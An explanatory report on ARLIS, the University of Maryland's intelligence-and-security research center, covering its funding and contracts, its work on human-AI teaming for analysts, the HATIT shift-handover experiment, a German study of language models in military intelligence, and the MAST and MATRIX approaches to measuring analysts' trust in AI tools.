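# ARLIS research on AI, autonomy and human-AI teams for intelligence work

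## What ARLIS is and why it studies AI for analysts

The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) is a research center at the University of Maryland, College Park, that works mainly for the US military and intelligence agencies. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security, which oversees defense intelligence, has sponsored it since its founding in 2018. (The Defense Department now uses the name Department of War, so the title in recent documents is Under Secretary of War.) Part of the laboratory's research covers how to design and test AI tools for intelligence analysts and security staff, and when to adopt them.

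ARLIS is a University Affiliated Research Center (UARC), a university laboratory with a long-term arrangement to do research for the Defense Department in specified areas. According to The Diamondback (2024), the university's student newspaper, ARLIS is the only one of the department's 15 UARCs that concentrates on intelligence and security.

According to its *Annual Report 2021* (2021), ARLIS began as the Center for Advanced Study of Language, which worked on the government's readiness in foreign languages, particularly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Linguists and psychologists still work there beside the engineers. The Department of Defense's *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence, Security Launches at University of Maryland* (2021) quotes Under Secretary Ronald Moultrie, who said at the official opening in December 2021 that intelligence and security need "both advanced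 technology and advanced human understanding". ARLIS said that year that it was working on AI because researchers around the world were reporting great progress, but the military and the intelligence agencies had not yet seen the full benefit in their daily operations.

ARLIS has four divisions, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). It had three until 2025, when it rebuilt its behavioral and social science work as a new division and added a quantum institute. Two of the four do most of the work relevant to analysts and AI.

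The Intelligent Human-Machine Systems division studies how operators, analysts and autonomous systems work together. Its staff develop and test AI systems that must perform reliably under uncertainty, in fields such as command and control. They also work on test methods for autonomous systems and on the ethics of using them. In its report for the previous year, ARLIS (2025) described testing both how an AI component behaves in isolation and what it contributes to the larger system.

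The Operational Innovation and Information division approaches AI from a behavioral perspective. Its researchers use large language models, AI that produces text, to build synthetic populations, which are simulated groups of people whose reactions planners can study. They also test AI tools that companies offer to the government, including tools for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from publicly available information. The human-machine researchers focus more on how people and AI work together.

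### How work and money reach the laboratory

Government offices hire ARLIS through a standing "indefinite delivery/indefinite quantity" contract, which fixes the terms and a spending ceiling in advance. An office that wants a study or a test then issues a task order, a funded instruction for one piece of work. Any authorized contracting officer in the department may place an order, and ARLIS advertises that the process takes weeks instead of months. Agencies outside the department can also hire ARLIS without a competition if the work falls within its core fields.

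The current contract dates from May 2024. It ran for one year at first, with up to four more years possible, according to The Diamondback. Its $500 million ceiling is a limit on what agencies may order, and is a poor guide to what ARLIS has received. HigherGov, a site that compiles procurement data, puts the share of the ceiling used at 15 percent and says the government awarded the contract without competition.

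According to the 2025 annual report, agencies had awarded the laboratory agreements worth about $445 million since 2018 and had legally committed, or obligated, more than $360 million. During calendar year 2025, ARLIS received $37 million across nine new contracts and another $25 million for existing projects. It counts roughly 100 agencies, program offices and private organizations as sponsors since its founding. A chart of employees by length of service adds up to 248 people. That total evidently includes students, because the 62 people it shows as new to the university match the year's intake of 7 staff, 22 faculty and 33 students.

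Other universities take part through the Intelligence and Security University Research Enterprise (INSURE), a consortium that ARLIS launched in 2020 and leads. It has 15 member institutions, according to ARLIS's *Call For Proposals*. ARLIS (2022) told a National Academies meeting that the consortium had 13 members in March 2022, six of which had secure facilities and researchers with security clearances. ARLIS's *INSURE Academic Consortium* lists benefits to members, including a clearer view of what the government wants to fund, use of ARLIS's contract for work that an agency can assign without a competition, and access to infrastructure for sensitive projects.

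An INSURE project can start when a member finds a sponsor, when several members develop a program together, or when an agency asks for expertise that the partners have. In each case, someone at ARLIS tracks the project and connects it to the laboratory's related work. ARLIS also provides its own seed money, and it held a competition to choose three "partnership seedlings," which run from 2024 through 2026. It funds AI TEST, an INSURE study of trust in AI tools led by researchers at Arizona State University. By 2025 the consortium's research awards had passed $37 million, coincidentally the same figure as the value of ARLIS's new contracts that year.

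Some research with ARLIS's name on it draws on neither channel. In 2021 the Army Research Laboratory chose the University of Maryland to lead a five-year program on AI and autonomy, worth $65 million according to one page of ARLIS's 2021 report and $68 million according to another. ARLIS led three projects in the program, including one on human-machine teaming. Professors elsewhere on campus are also ARLIS affiliates and hold their own grants. "ARLIS research" can therefore mean a study by ARLIS staff, a study ARLIS paid another university to do, or an affiliate's work funded by someone else, so it is worth checking which before crediting ARLIS.

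### What an analyst does, and where AI comes in

For more than 80 years, US intelligence agencies have organized their work as a cycle of collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. Suppose that an analyst has to say whether a foreign army is about to move troops to a border. In plain steps, the work goes like this:

1. **Collecting.** The analyst gathers satellite images, intercepted messages, news stories, social media posts and earlier assessments.
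2. **Sifting.** Most of this material is irrelevant. The analyst discards it, and gets the rest translated and put in order.
3. **Comparing sources.** Do the trucks in the photograph fit the message about fuel deliveries? Do two reports that agree come from the same informant, and so count only once?
4. **Judging.** The movement could be an attack, an exercise or a bluff. The analyst decides which explanation fits best, and how sure to be.
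5. **Reporting.** The written assessment has to let a decision-maker tell facts from inferences, and see how confident the analyst is.

Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, sketch how AI might move through these steps. Grunspan is a retired CIA officer, and the other two are strategists in the agency's digital directorate. In the first phase, AI takes over repetitive work, mostly in collecting and sifting, while people supervise it and verify its output. In the second, AI combines material from many sources, while analysts steer the hypotheses and question the results. In the third, AI monitors world events and develops strategies, while people oversee it and make the final decision.

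By its own account, this proposal depends on substantial advances in AI and related technologies. But its early part is no longer hypothetical. In *Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis*, Vogel (2026) describes AI as already in use or under consideration at every level of analysis, from tactical questions to strategic ones. She argues that agencies need to consider human factors before they design and deploy the tools.

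How easily an analyst can catch an AI tool's mistakes depends partly on the step at which the tool is used. An analyst can send a doubtful translation to a second translator. But if a tool suggests three explanations for a troop movement and leaves out the right one, the analyst sees no sign that it is missing. The same problem arises when a summary drops one source's doubts, or when a briefing at a change of shift is poor. The Human-Agent Teaming for Intelligence Tasks experiment (HATIT) tests AI support for these shift handovers.

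Even an accurate tool can fail in use. Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for the US Air Force at RAND, a research organization, in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*. They advised the service to respect analysts' weariness with new tools and to favor tools that fit existing routines and need less training. They also warned that analysts' skills may decline once AI does part of the work. They advised analysts to learn the limits of a system's training data, because analysts who know those limits can often anticipate where the system will go wrong.

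### Trusting a tool too much or too little

A human-AI team is a group of people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. ARLIS documents often call this "human-machine teaming". Calling AI a teammate implies more than calling it a tool, and for now it is partly an aspiration. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described the research intelligence agencies would need to have "trusted teammates, not simply assistive devices".

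In this field, trust is the willingness to depend on another party's actions without being able to fully monitor or control them. An analyst who rechecked every line of a tool's output would not need to trust it, but would also save no time by using it. More trust isn't always better, so researchers hope to find calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is at the task. ARLIS calls this "appropriate trust" and treats it as something to assess and then sustain as conditions change.

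In an invented example, an analyst has 1,000 foreign-language reports and time to read 200 of them. Only 100 of the 1,000 matter. An AI tool sorts them all overnight and flags 135, of which 90 matter and 45 do not. It sets aside the other 865, including 10 that matter. The tool has sorted 945 reports correctly, so its maker can truthfully advertise 94.5 percent accuracy.

An analyst who distrusts the tool ignores it and reads 200 reports at random, of which 20 will matter on average. An analyst who trusts it completely reads only the 135 flagged reports and finds 90 that matter, but the 10 that the tool missed are never read.

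Suppose the tool handles one dialect badly. It set aside 60 reports in that dialect, including 8 of the 10 important ones it missed. An analyst who knows about this weakness reads the 135 flagged reports and then those 60. The analyst has then read 195 reports, which is still within the limit, and found 98 of the 100 that matter.

The same tool, with the same accuracy, led to 20, 90 or 98 useful reports, depending on how the person used it. Researchers use the term joint performance for how well a person and an AI system do a task together, as opposed to how well either does alone. The example also shows why calibration has to be specific to a task. A general feeling that the tool is "about 95 percent right" would not have led anyone to check the dialect pile, and the missing reports might have been the most important.

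The analyst can't act on the dialect until someone finds out about it through test and evaluation, which means gathering evidence, before and during use, on whether a system works and whether it works for its intended users. Testing has to continue during use because a new slang term or type of vehicle can make an old score meaningless. For this reason, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021) recommends making evaluation part of regular maintenance.

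### Neutrality and the public record

A tester has to be impartial for its findings to be useful. ARLIS's *Research & Impact* describes the organization as "a neutral party focused on the public interest". According to ARLIS's *About*, a UARC serves the public interest rather than corporate shareholders, and has to combine technical skill with objectivity. Its long relationship with its sponsors also gives it access to their information and knowledge of their needs, which an outside tester would usually lack. ARLIS is also a nonprofit and puts its revenue back into research, facilities and education.

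The argument is persuasive when it comes to companies, because a laboratory with no shareholders has little reason to prefer one vendor's product to another's. It is weaker when it comes to the government, because the offices that pay for ARLIS's work often build, buy or use the tools themselves. In 2021, for example, ARLIS tested text-processing software for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to speed up the military's adoption of AI, and the sponsor of the tests was also developing the software. ARLIS also builds its own AI tools, including some that help officials decide which documents to classify.

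None of this is evidence that ARLIS has slanted a result to please a client, and having about 100 sponsors makes it less dependent on any one of them. The public documents make a good case that ARLIS is independent of vendors, but they offer much less evidence that it is independent of its customers. One example of such evidence would be a test that led a sponsor to drop a system it favored.

Such an example may well exist in classified form. ARLIS does both classified and unclassified research, and many of its customers could not publish an evaluation without revealing what their tools can and cannot do. The "Outcomes" lists for many projects in the laboratory's 2025 annual report contain almost no data. For AI assurance, the work of finding and managing an AI system's risks so that its use can be justified, ARLIS lists "new tradecraft for testing and evaluating AI systems at the point of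 use" but gives no error rates, number of systems tested or comparison with earlier methods. In another entry, ARLIS describes a series of workshops on AI ethics as "shaping Department policy on ethical AI adoption" but does not identify the policy. These lists are decent evidence of what the laboratory works on, but an outsider needs published studies that report their methods and results to judge whether the work succeeded.

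## Defining an AI's role in a team and testing it on shift handovers

*There is No “AI” in Teams* (Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues, 2021) tries to define what would count as an AI teammate for analysts, using existing research on human teams, psychology and AI. It is a literature review that ends in a model, and it contains no new experiment. ARLIS paid for the report from its internal research funds, and five of the seven authors worked there.

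### Who counts as a team member

The report's definition of a team is stricter than everyday usage. A team has at least three members who interact, depend on one another, share goals and have different roles, and there is a clear line between members and outsiders. If one member is an AI, at least two others must be human, and the AI must be able to communicate with more than one of them.

This definition excludes one analyst with one chatbot, because the two form a pair and the chatbot is a personal assistant. It also excludes ten analysts who each consult their own chatbot, even if the ten people are a team, and a single operator who controls a swarm of robots.

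The rule requires a third member because a second person brings in a relationship that the AI can disturb. Suppose a day analyst asks the AI about last night's reports instead of calling the colleague who wrote them. The answer comes faster, but nobody hears the doubts that the colleague didn't write down. An experiment with one user at a time could not detect that loss. The threshold is still a choice, since Carter-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers accept teams of two. Their rule excludes one person working alone with a chatbot, which is a very common use.

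The AI must also be able to act without explicit orders and have a representation of the team's goals that it can share with the others. A voice assistant that only answers commands is therefore a shared resource rather than a teammate. In the report's main example, a disaster rescue, a ground vehicle has orders to search one area, detects more likely signs of people in another, and alerts the crew. It must still obey its orders, because the report requires that an AI teammate never go against a direct order or the team's goals. The report does not explain what should happen if the two conflict and nobody answers the alert.

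Under these rules, the same software can be a team member in one office and a tool in another. A language model is an assistant when one analyst uses it privately. It could be a team member if it worked in a watch office's shared channel, tracked the whole office's goals and alerted whoever needed to know.

### Objections to the word "teammate"

Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that teamwork is inherently human, so machines, like animals, can help a team but never belong to it. Carter-Browne and colleagues call this argument circular because it assumes its conclusion in the definition. They then answer three narrower objections.

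People readily attribute human traits to machines, and when a machine passes for a colleague, they expect human understanding that it cannot provide. The report recommends that an AI present itself as an AI and be frank about its limits. This addresses deliberate deception well, but it addresses people's tendency to humanize machines less well, because a chatbot can identify itself as software in every message and still come across as a thoughtful colleague. The report itself cites research on bomb disposal units whose members called their robot a teammate.

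The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) supports the report's position. Its committee held that "teammate" does not imply humanness, and that an AI can belong to a team if it takes on a role and works interdependently with the others. It compared this to human-animal pairs, which "make good teams", although a handler and a dog would be one member short of a team under the ARLIS definition.

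Another objection is that an AI cannot trust. Groom and Nass argue that trust takes more than depending on someone. Both sides must also understand that they will suffer if that trust fails, which machines, in their view, cannot do. Carter-Browne and colleagues concede that AI has no emotional trust but argue that it can have "cognitive" trust, meaning expectations about how competent and reliable a teammate is. It could record how often each person's input proved correct. They argue that it would also be vulnerable, because its own output gets worse when that input is bad.

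This is their least convincing reply. A spreadsheet also produces a wrong total when someone types in a wrong figure, and nobody would say it had trusted the typist. It would still be useful to build software that weighs its human sources by their track record, but that software would have to keep scores on colleagues. The report warns that managers might see such data, and that staff would need to know about the monitoring and consent to it.

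The replies also do not fully address responsibility. The report quotes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who holds that "only humans are responsible legally and morally". It responds that people must control AI through legal and social means, which largely concedes his point. Calling the software a teammate does not change who must answer for a wrong intelligence assessment.

The last objection is that AI is too inflexible. People build causal models and can reason about things they have never encountered, while the AI of the time mostly matched new data to patterns in old data. Carter-Browne and colleagues reply that a teammate needs flexibility only within its own task. That reply is reasonable for a drone looking for survivors, but weaker for intelligence analysis, where the task includes noticing that this year's military exercise is unlike the previous ten.

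The 2021 report said that AI teammates could take over simple routine tasks, but it expressed only a hope that AI would one day help a team adapt to unfamiliar problems. It cited research in which teams had poorer outcomes when their AI was limited to three-word utterances, and it expressed doubt that designers could yet give an AI a human-like personality. Current language models converse at length, adopt a personality on request and take on unfamiliar work in many fields from plain instructions. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from passive tools to active collaborators, but describes joint decision-making by people and AI as still underdeveloped.

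The report also noted that most systems change only when developers release an update, so people may be working with what is in effect a new AI after a shift change. That is still a problem for anyone who has learned the old version's weaknesses.

### The model, worked through an example

Carter-Browne and colleagues organize what an AI teammate would need by adapting a standard model from research on human teams. The model starts with inputs, which are what members bring to the team, such as skills or training data. Processes are what members do together over time, such as communicating and coordinating. Emergent states, such as trust and cohesion, develop from these processes as the team works. Outputs are the results, including the finished work and how satisfied people are with it. These outputs then become inputs to the next round.

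The model applies this sequence at four levels: the individual human, the individual AI, the team, and the organization with the society around it. The task and the passage of time affect all four.

The report briefly describes an AI that helps intelligence analysts find useful items in public social media. The AI starts as a novice and improves as analysts correct it. The table adds invented details to this example: three analysts and the AI are looking for signs that a foreign army is about to move.

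| Level | Inputs | Processes | Emergent states | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | One analyst reads the local language, another can identify vehicles | Checking flagged posts and correcting errors | Trust in the AI, and a mental picture of what it does well | Verified findings, but also stress |
| AI | Training data with little local slang | Sorting posts, explaining its choices, learning from corrections | Estimates of how reliable each analyst's corrections are | Flagged posts, error rates, new training data |
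| Team | The mix of skills on the shift | Sharing findings and settling disagreements | Common knowledge of who knows what | A joint assessment |
| Organization | Performance reviews and legal limits | Monitoring staff and adopting new technology | The institution's trust in AI | The productivity of the whole office |

In the first week the AI flags hundreds of irrelevant posts because it misreads the slang. The analysts spend hours correcting it and finish fewer reports. If their managers count only finished reports, the analysts get poor reviews. They stop correcting the AI, it stays a novice, and they conclude that it was never any good. The problem started with the performance reviews, though it would look like bad software. Carter-Browne and colleagues recommend making training the AI an explicit part of the analysts' job and allowing for the extra work when judging their other results.

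If the managers do that, they can reverse the loop, so that corrections improve the AI, its better flags save the analysts time, and the analysts have a reason to keep correcting it.

The example suggests several design requirements. The AI should record who made each correction, so that it can send a question about slang to the linguist and one about a truck to the vehicle specialist. It should show how the posts it is reading differ from its training data, so that analysts can tell a quiet day from a day of unfamiliar slang. When an update changes the AI's behavior, the incoming shift should be told what changed. Analysts must also be able to redirect the AI in the middle of a task, and it should hold back minor alerts while people are busy. Findings should be routed carefully also because, according to research the report reviews, human teams tend to discuss what everyone already knows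 and make worse decisions when facts known to only one member go unshared.

The model is useful as a checklist but has had little testing as a theory. The report argues that all of the model's many factors are necessary for effective teamwork with AI, but the evidence does not establish this. Much of the evidence comes from teams made up only of people, and in one cited study of "human-robot" pairs, a person played the robot. The model also does not weight its factors, so it does not help a designer with a limited budget choose which problems to fix. The report leaves how to test such teams to future work.

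### HATIT and the problem of shift handovers

Some of the same researchers were already working on HATIT, the handover experiment, when the report appeared. HATIT had begun almost a year earlier, in July 2020, so it was not designed to test the finished model. The Army Research Office, not ARLIS, funded it with $616,700 over three years, according to the University of Maryland (2020). The lead researcher, Susannah Paletz, was an ARLIS affiliate but held her post in Maryland's College of Information Studies. The partners included Duquesne University and a Fraunhofer software engineering center.

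The University of Maryland's *Human-Agent Teaming on Intelligence Tasks* (HATIT) examines what happens when one analyst takes over from another. The two are a team, but they work at different times. The outgoing analyst may have noticed something and not written it down, or may have written down something wrong. The incoming analyst has hundreds of pages to read and may be unable to ask questions. HATIT identifies two typical failures, missing inaccuracies and ignoring information that might be relevant. The researchers wanted to know whether chatbot-style AI would reduce such problems or make them worse, and how people could cope with the AI's own blind spots.

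*Developing HATIT* (Paletz, Kane and colleagues, 2024) describes a handover task and the web platform it runs on, which the team designed after interviewing intelligence professionals. The task includes hundreds of pages of material and 59 documents. It is set in a fictional world, so no participant knows the answer from the news or needs a security clearance. The platform also measures what people do and how they perceive the work.

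For a first trial, the team made a simple AI agent called Illuminate. It summarized documents in a conversational style and produced topic models of social media, which group posts by words that tend to occur together. By the standard of the ARLIS report, an agent that only did these things would be a tool rather than a teammate, because neither task requires it to track its team's goals.

Participants went through training and screening before the main task. One group had Illuminate and the other had no AI. The researchers ran the comparison before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

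The main positive result was about transactive memory, a team's knowledge of who knows what. Nobody on a watch team can remember everything, so each person remembers some things and relies on the others for the rest. If the night analyst has studied fuel deliveries and the day analyst knows this, the day analyst can get an answer without rereading the file. If the day analyst wrongly believes a third colleague covered fuel, he or she asks the wrong person or doesn't ask at all. Transactive memory is accurate when team members are right about who knows what.

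Paletz and colleagues found that transactive memory, or knowledge of who knows what, was more accurate in the group with AI. This matters because an earlier meta-analysis, which Carter-Browne and colleagues cite, linked team performance more strongly to transactive memory than to shared mental models, meaning similar pictures of the task. But accurate transactive memory doesn't guarantee an accurate assessment, since two analysts can each know what the other has read and still both mistake an exercise for an attack.

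The group with AI also reported a heavier workload, specifically more frustration and time pressure. The abstract gives no explanation. The summaries may have added reading to every shift, or people may have lost time learning a new tool. Practice would help only with the second problem.

Both findings are hard to judge because the published abstract gives no sample size, effect sizes or result for the quality of the analysis, and a search found no fuller public account. The gain in transactive memory could be large or barely noticeable, and it can't be weighed against the added frustration. Paletz and colleagues conclude that HATIT can effectively test different AI interventions. The results show that the platform can detect differences between groups, but not whether those differences lead to better intelligence.

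They also reveal little about current models. Illuminate summarized and sorted, while a current model can also propose explanations, argue for them and draft the assessment. Its summaries might be less frustrating if they were better, but might create a different problem if they were also more persuasive. According to an article published by the CIA (2026), analysts may give generative AI too much weight because it sounds authoritative, and may pass convincing but wrong hypotheses on to colleagues. This could easily happen at a handover, because the incoming analyst may not know which sentences came from the colleague and which from the AI. Researchers could test this on HATIT by replacing Illuminate with a current model and planting errors in its summaries.

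### A German experiment that scored the analysis

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025), a study with no connection to ARLIS, measured what the HATIT abstract leaves out. The participants were soldiers studying intelligence at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, 14 with AI and 15 without. Each worked alone for 30 minutes on 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria. The AI group could put questions to a language model, read automatic summaries and see the names of people and places highlighted. The other group had a keyword search.

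Seven experienced military analysts did the same task without AI or a time limit, taking almost four hours on average, and their answers were used as the standard. The group with AI averaged 18.2 points and the group without it 11.5. This is a large effect, a little over one standard deviation, though its true size is uncertain with a sample of 29. The AI group's probability estimates were also closer to the experts'. The AI group was no more confident in its judgments than the other group.

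The clearest gains were on short factual questions, such as how many people were hurt. Nitzl and colleagues found no significant difference on questions that called for an argument, and concluded that the benefit shrinks as information becomes more complex and ambiguous. That may be right, but two of the three sets of these harder questions came late in the test, when both groups were running out of time. The AI group still scored somewhat higher on all three sets, and a study this small could easily miss a modest benefit.

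The language model did worst where the right answer was "none" or "nothing". Two trick questions were about things the articles gave no evidence of, including which other nations had joined the American air strike that followed, and the AI search got both wrong. An analyst on a real watch often has to report that there is no sign of something, and a tool that always finds a passage to quote is dangerous for that purpose.

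The two experiments complement each other, but their results can't be combined. The Munich study shows that a language model can help one person under time pressure give answers closer to those of experts. It involved no teams by the ARLIS definition, so it offers no evidence on whether a wrong answer would go uncorrected at a handover. HATIT studied the handover, but with an older and simpler agent, and its public results don't show whether the analysts got the answer right.

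## Measuring whether analysts trust an AI tool

Researchers usually measure trust in a system by letting people use it and then giving them a questionnaire. A common one has 12 statements, such as "I can trust the system" and "The system looks deceptive", and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The average measures how much they trust the system, but not whether they should or whether they work better with it.

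*Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2024) recounts how a Patriot missile system identified allied jets as enemy aircraft during the Iraq war. The operators approved its recommendation to attack, and American and British pilots died. If those operators had filled in a trust questionnaire beforehand, high scores would have seemed like a good result, even though their trust was misplaced.

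A sound tool can also fail because nobody wants to use it. NIST, the US standards agency, has pointed out in a draft report on trust that meeting technical requirements won't ensure that people adopt a system, because the user decides whether to trust it. Erin Chiou of Arizona State University explains low trust as a mismatch with expectations about a technology's purpose, process or performance (*Trust, but verify*, ASU News, 2023).

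A questionnaire also has to specify who or what people are trusting. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teams, separates trust in the AI from trust between human teammates, trust in the mixed team and trust in the organization that uses the system. At a shift handover, an analyst might trust the colleague who is leaving but not the software that summarized the colleague's notes.

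### Turning analytic standards into a checklist

Chiou now leads AI TEST, the trust study that ARLIS funds. The study builds on several years of research done outside ARLIS. That research began with the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), devised by a team in a 2019 government-industry exchange program sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security.

MAST takes its criteria from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards of "analytic tradecraft" that US agencies use to guide and grade their human analysts. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) applies the directive's nine standards to software and scores it on each as 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) or 3 (excellent).

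The table scores an invented tool that reads 400 reports every night and summarizes what they say about foreign troops near a border.

| Standard | What it asks for | The invented tool | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | The quality and credibility of sources and methods | Links each sentence to a report, but doesn't rate the informant | 2 |
| Uncertainty | How sure the conclusions are, and why | States everything with equal confidence | 0 |
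| Distinguishing | Evidence kept apart from assumptions and judgments | Marks its own inferences in another color | 3 |
| Analysis of alternatives | Other plausible explanations | Offers only one | 0 |
| Customer relevance | Information that meets the user's needs | Lets the analyst pick a region and a military unit | 2 |
| Logical argumentation | Clear reasoning from evidence to conclusion | Lists the evidence, but not how it weighed conflicting reports | 1 |
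| Consistency | What has changed since earlier judgments, and why | Shows and explains every change since the previous night | 3 |
| Accuracy | Correct, precisely worded judgments | Comes with test results for the main language, but not for a local dialect | 1 |
| Visualization | Graphics that clarify the analysis | Plots each sighting on a clear map | 3 |

The total is 15 out of 27. A second tool could also reach 15 with excellent scores for uncertainty and alternatives, but no map and no record of changes. An analyst trying to tell an attack from a bluff would probably do better with the second tool, so the separate scores are more useful than the total.

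Blasch and colleagues do not expect every tool to do well on every standard. One of their sample scorecards rates a program that matches chat messages to objects in surveillance video. The program gets 0 for alternatives, but they consider it adequate because real-time reporting leaves little time to weigh other options. They let users decide what score is good enough.

The scorecard helps people ask a developer pointed questions, but it does not replace counting errors. The chat-matching program gets full marks for accuracy because people can check its output by eye, and the scorecard includes no error rate. Blasch and colleagues also describe their sample ratings as notional.

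### What 169 officers and analysts did with it

In a study funded by the Department of Homeland Security, Salehi and colleagues, most of them at Arizona State, tested whether MAST ratings correspond to trust. They built two systems, each in a high-MAST and a low-MAST version. The high-MAST versions had features meant to earn good ratings, such as explanations and details about the training data, while the low-MAST versions had little beyond what the task required. The team recruited 177 specialists, randomly assigned each to one version, and analyzed data from 169 of them.

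Facewise compares an ID photo with a photo from an airport checkpoint and judges whether they show the same person. The participants were 146 airport security officers, and at least 40 of the 80 photo pairs were deliberately hard. The algorithm had been 95 percent accurate in its original tests but was only about 56 percent accurate on difficult images, little better than chance. The officers knew that it could make mistakes, but not how often.

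READIT sorts news articles into topics and summarizes them. Twenty-three intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security used it to look for a terrorist plot in the news of a fictional city. Some articles were red herrings that pointed to other plausible threats. Each analyst wrote a 250-word report, which researchers graded from 1 to 5 against the known answer.

For this study the MAST scale ran from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, so totals could range from 9 to 36.

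| Average result | Facewise, high-MAST | Facewise, low-MAST | READIT, high-MAST | READIT, low-MAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total (9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| General trust (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Task performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 2.82 out of 5 | 3.33 out of 5 |

The high-MAST versions got clearly better MAST ratings. The difference in general trust was statistically significant for the officers but not for the analysts, whose groups of 11 and 12 were too small to detect anything but a large effect. On a second trust questionnaire, the only significant difference was in how much the analysts believed in READIT's purpose.

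Performance did not differ significantly between versions of either system. Officers with the high-MAST version took about two seconds longer over each decision and were slightly more accurate, while analysts with the richer version of READIT got slightly lower grades. The differences in accuracy and grades could easily be due to chance.

Salehi and colleagues also found that people who gave a system higher MAST ratings tended to report more trust in it. MAST ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in the officers' trust scores and about 60 percent in the analysts'. But the same people filled in both forms in one sitting, and anyone who liked the tool was likely to rate it generously on both. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is a cleaner test, and it showed a weaker relationship. The extra features raised the officers' MAST ratings by roughly one standard deviation but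 their general trust by only about 0.4 standard deviations.

The accuracy ratings are a reason for caution, because people seem to have rated how much the tool disclosed about its accuracy rather than how often it was right. The two versions of each system shared the same core algorithms, yet the officers rated accuracy at 2.82 for the high-MAST Facewise and 2.42 for the low-MAST one. Among the analysts the gap was wider, at 3.18 and 1.92. Each question came with a description of the relevant features, which for accuracy included confidence scores or documents about testing.

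The ratings for alternatives followed a similar pattern. In intelligence analysis, an alternative is a different explanation of the evidence. The analysts gave the high-MAST READIT an average of 2.91, close to "good", although it could only rearrange a chart so that related topics appeared together. A tool can evidently score well on this standard without offering a second explanation. The low-MAST version, which was described as unable to show alternatives, got 1.25.

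The study had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether either version improved on unaided work. By a rough calculation for Facewise, an algorithm that got 95 percent of easy pairs and 56 percent of hard ones right would score about 75 percent on an even mix. That is discouraging, because the officers scored almost exactly the same with its help.

Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people's trust was calibrated. They suggest that such an analysis may be possible for Facewise, where every recommendation is either right or wrong. Researchers could count how often officers accepted the right recommendations and how often they accepted the wrong ones. This analysis would be harder for READIT, which helps people search but doesn't recommend an answer.

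### Designing a tool to score well

*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) turns the checklist into a design method, using READIT as an example. Designers first decide which tasks the tool should help with and set a target score for each MAST standard. They then sketch features that might reach those targets, combine them into mock-ups, and ask people outside the team to rate the mock-ups. They build a working prototype only after this review, and prospective users test it on realistic tasks.

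The first READIT was a tool for monitoring social media. In its test scenario, an analyst tracked public opinion about a new US consulate in London. The team recruited 43 people online, who saw a demonstration of one version or the other but did not use it themselves. The high-MAST mock-up got better ratings on eight of the nine standards and more trust. Pilot participants and the project's stakeholders then indicated that the tool would not work as a credible prototype for real analysts, and the team had no suitable data to run it on. The team redesigned READIT around an existing set of fictional news reports, and the 23 analysts tested the redesigned tool.

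Asking the eventual users is therefore a useful safeguard in the method, since it exposed problems that were not apparent from the good ratings. It also showed that a rating can mean little when people have only watched a demonstration.

The analysts with the high-MAST version took about 10 minutes longer on average, on a task meant to last roughly an hour, but their reports were no better. Cohen and colleagues also estimated which features were associated with which kinds of trust. The "About" tab, which described the tool and its technology, had the strongest association with belief in the tool's purpose. The association was about half as strong for the panel where analysts could read summaries and open the original articles. With 23 participants, this ranking may not hold up. If it did, it would be worrying, because analysts catch bad summaries by reading the original articles.

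### AI TEST and the idea of responsivity

Chiou leads AI TEST with Jamie Gorman, also a professor of human systems engineering at Arizona State. Julie Marble, who directs the Intelligent Human-Machine Systems division at ARLIS, supports the project.

They start from the view that the usual trust questionnaires suit older machines used under "supervisory control", where a person watches an automated system and decides whether to accept its output. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee argue that this picture is too narrow for AI that works with people on uncertain, changing tasks. In such work, trust also depends on how the machine responds to the person from moment to moment.

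They call this quality responsivity, the ability to anticipate what would be useful and provide it as situations vary. It differs from reliability, which is how consistently a tool performs its function, and from usability, which is how easily a person can operate it. A summarizer could be reliable because its summaries are nearly always correct, and usable because its search box is simple. It would be responsive if it also detected that an analyst had never opened the one report that contradicted a draft, and flagged this before the draft went to a supervisor.

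Chiou and Lee began with 15 known problems in work with machines and grouped them into five criteria. They then searched for studies that might support or contradict the list, found 2,981 titles, and set aside 315 for close reading. By September 2025 the list had grown to six criteria with 23 items, according to Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*:

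- **Functionality:** the machine has the resources it needs for its task.
- **Anticipation:** it predicts what the person will need and detects information the person has missed.
- **Collaboration:** it makes clear who does what, and takes the initiative when appropriate.
- **Contextualization:** it monitors changes in its surroundings and adapts to them.
- **Alignment:** it puts shared goals ahead of individual ones.
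- **Communication:** it exchanges information efficiently and reports its limitations in time.

In the resulting questionnaire, MATRIX, people rate how well the machine does each item, how beneficial it would be, and how often it comes up. A low mark for noticing missed reports therefore matters more for a tool used in a watch office than for one that only converts file formats. In a survey by Lee and colleagues, machines scored significantly higher on tasks they were suited for than on tasks they were not, which suggests that MATRIX measures more than general goodwill toward a machine.

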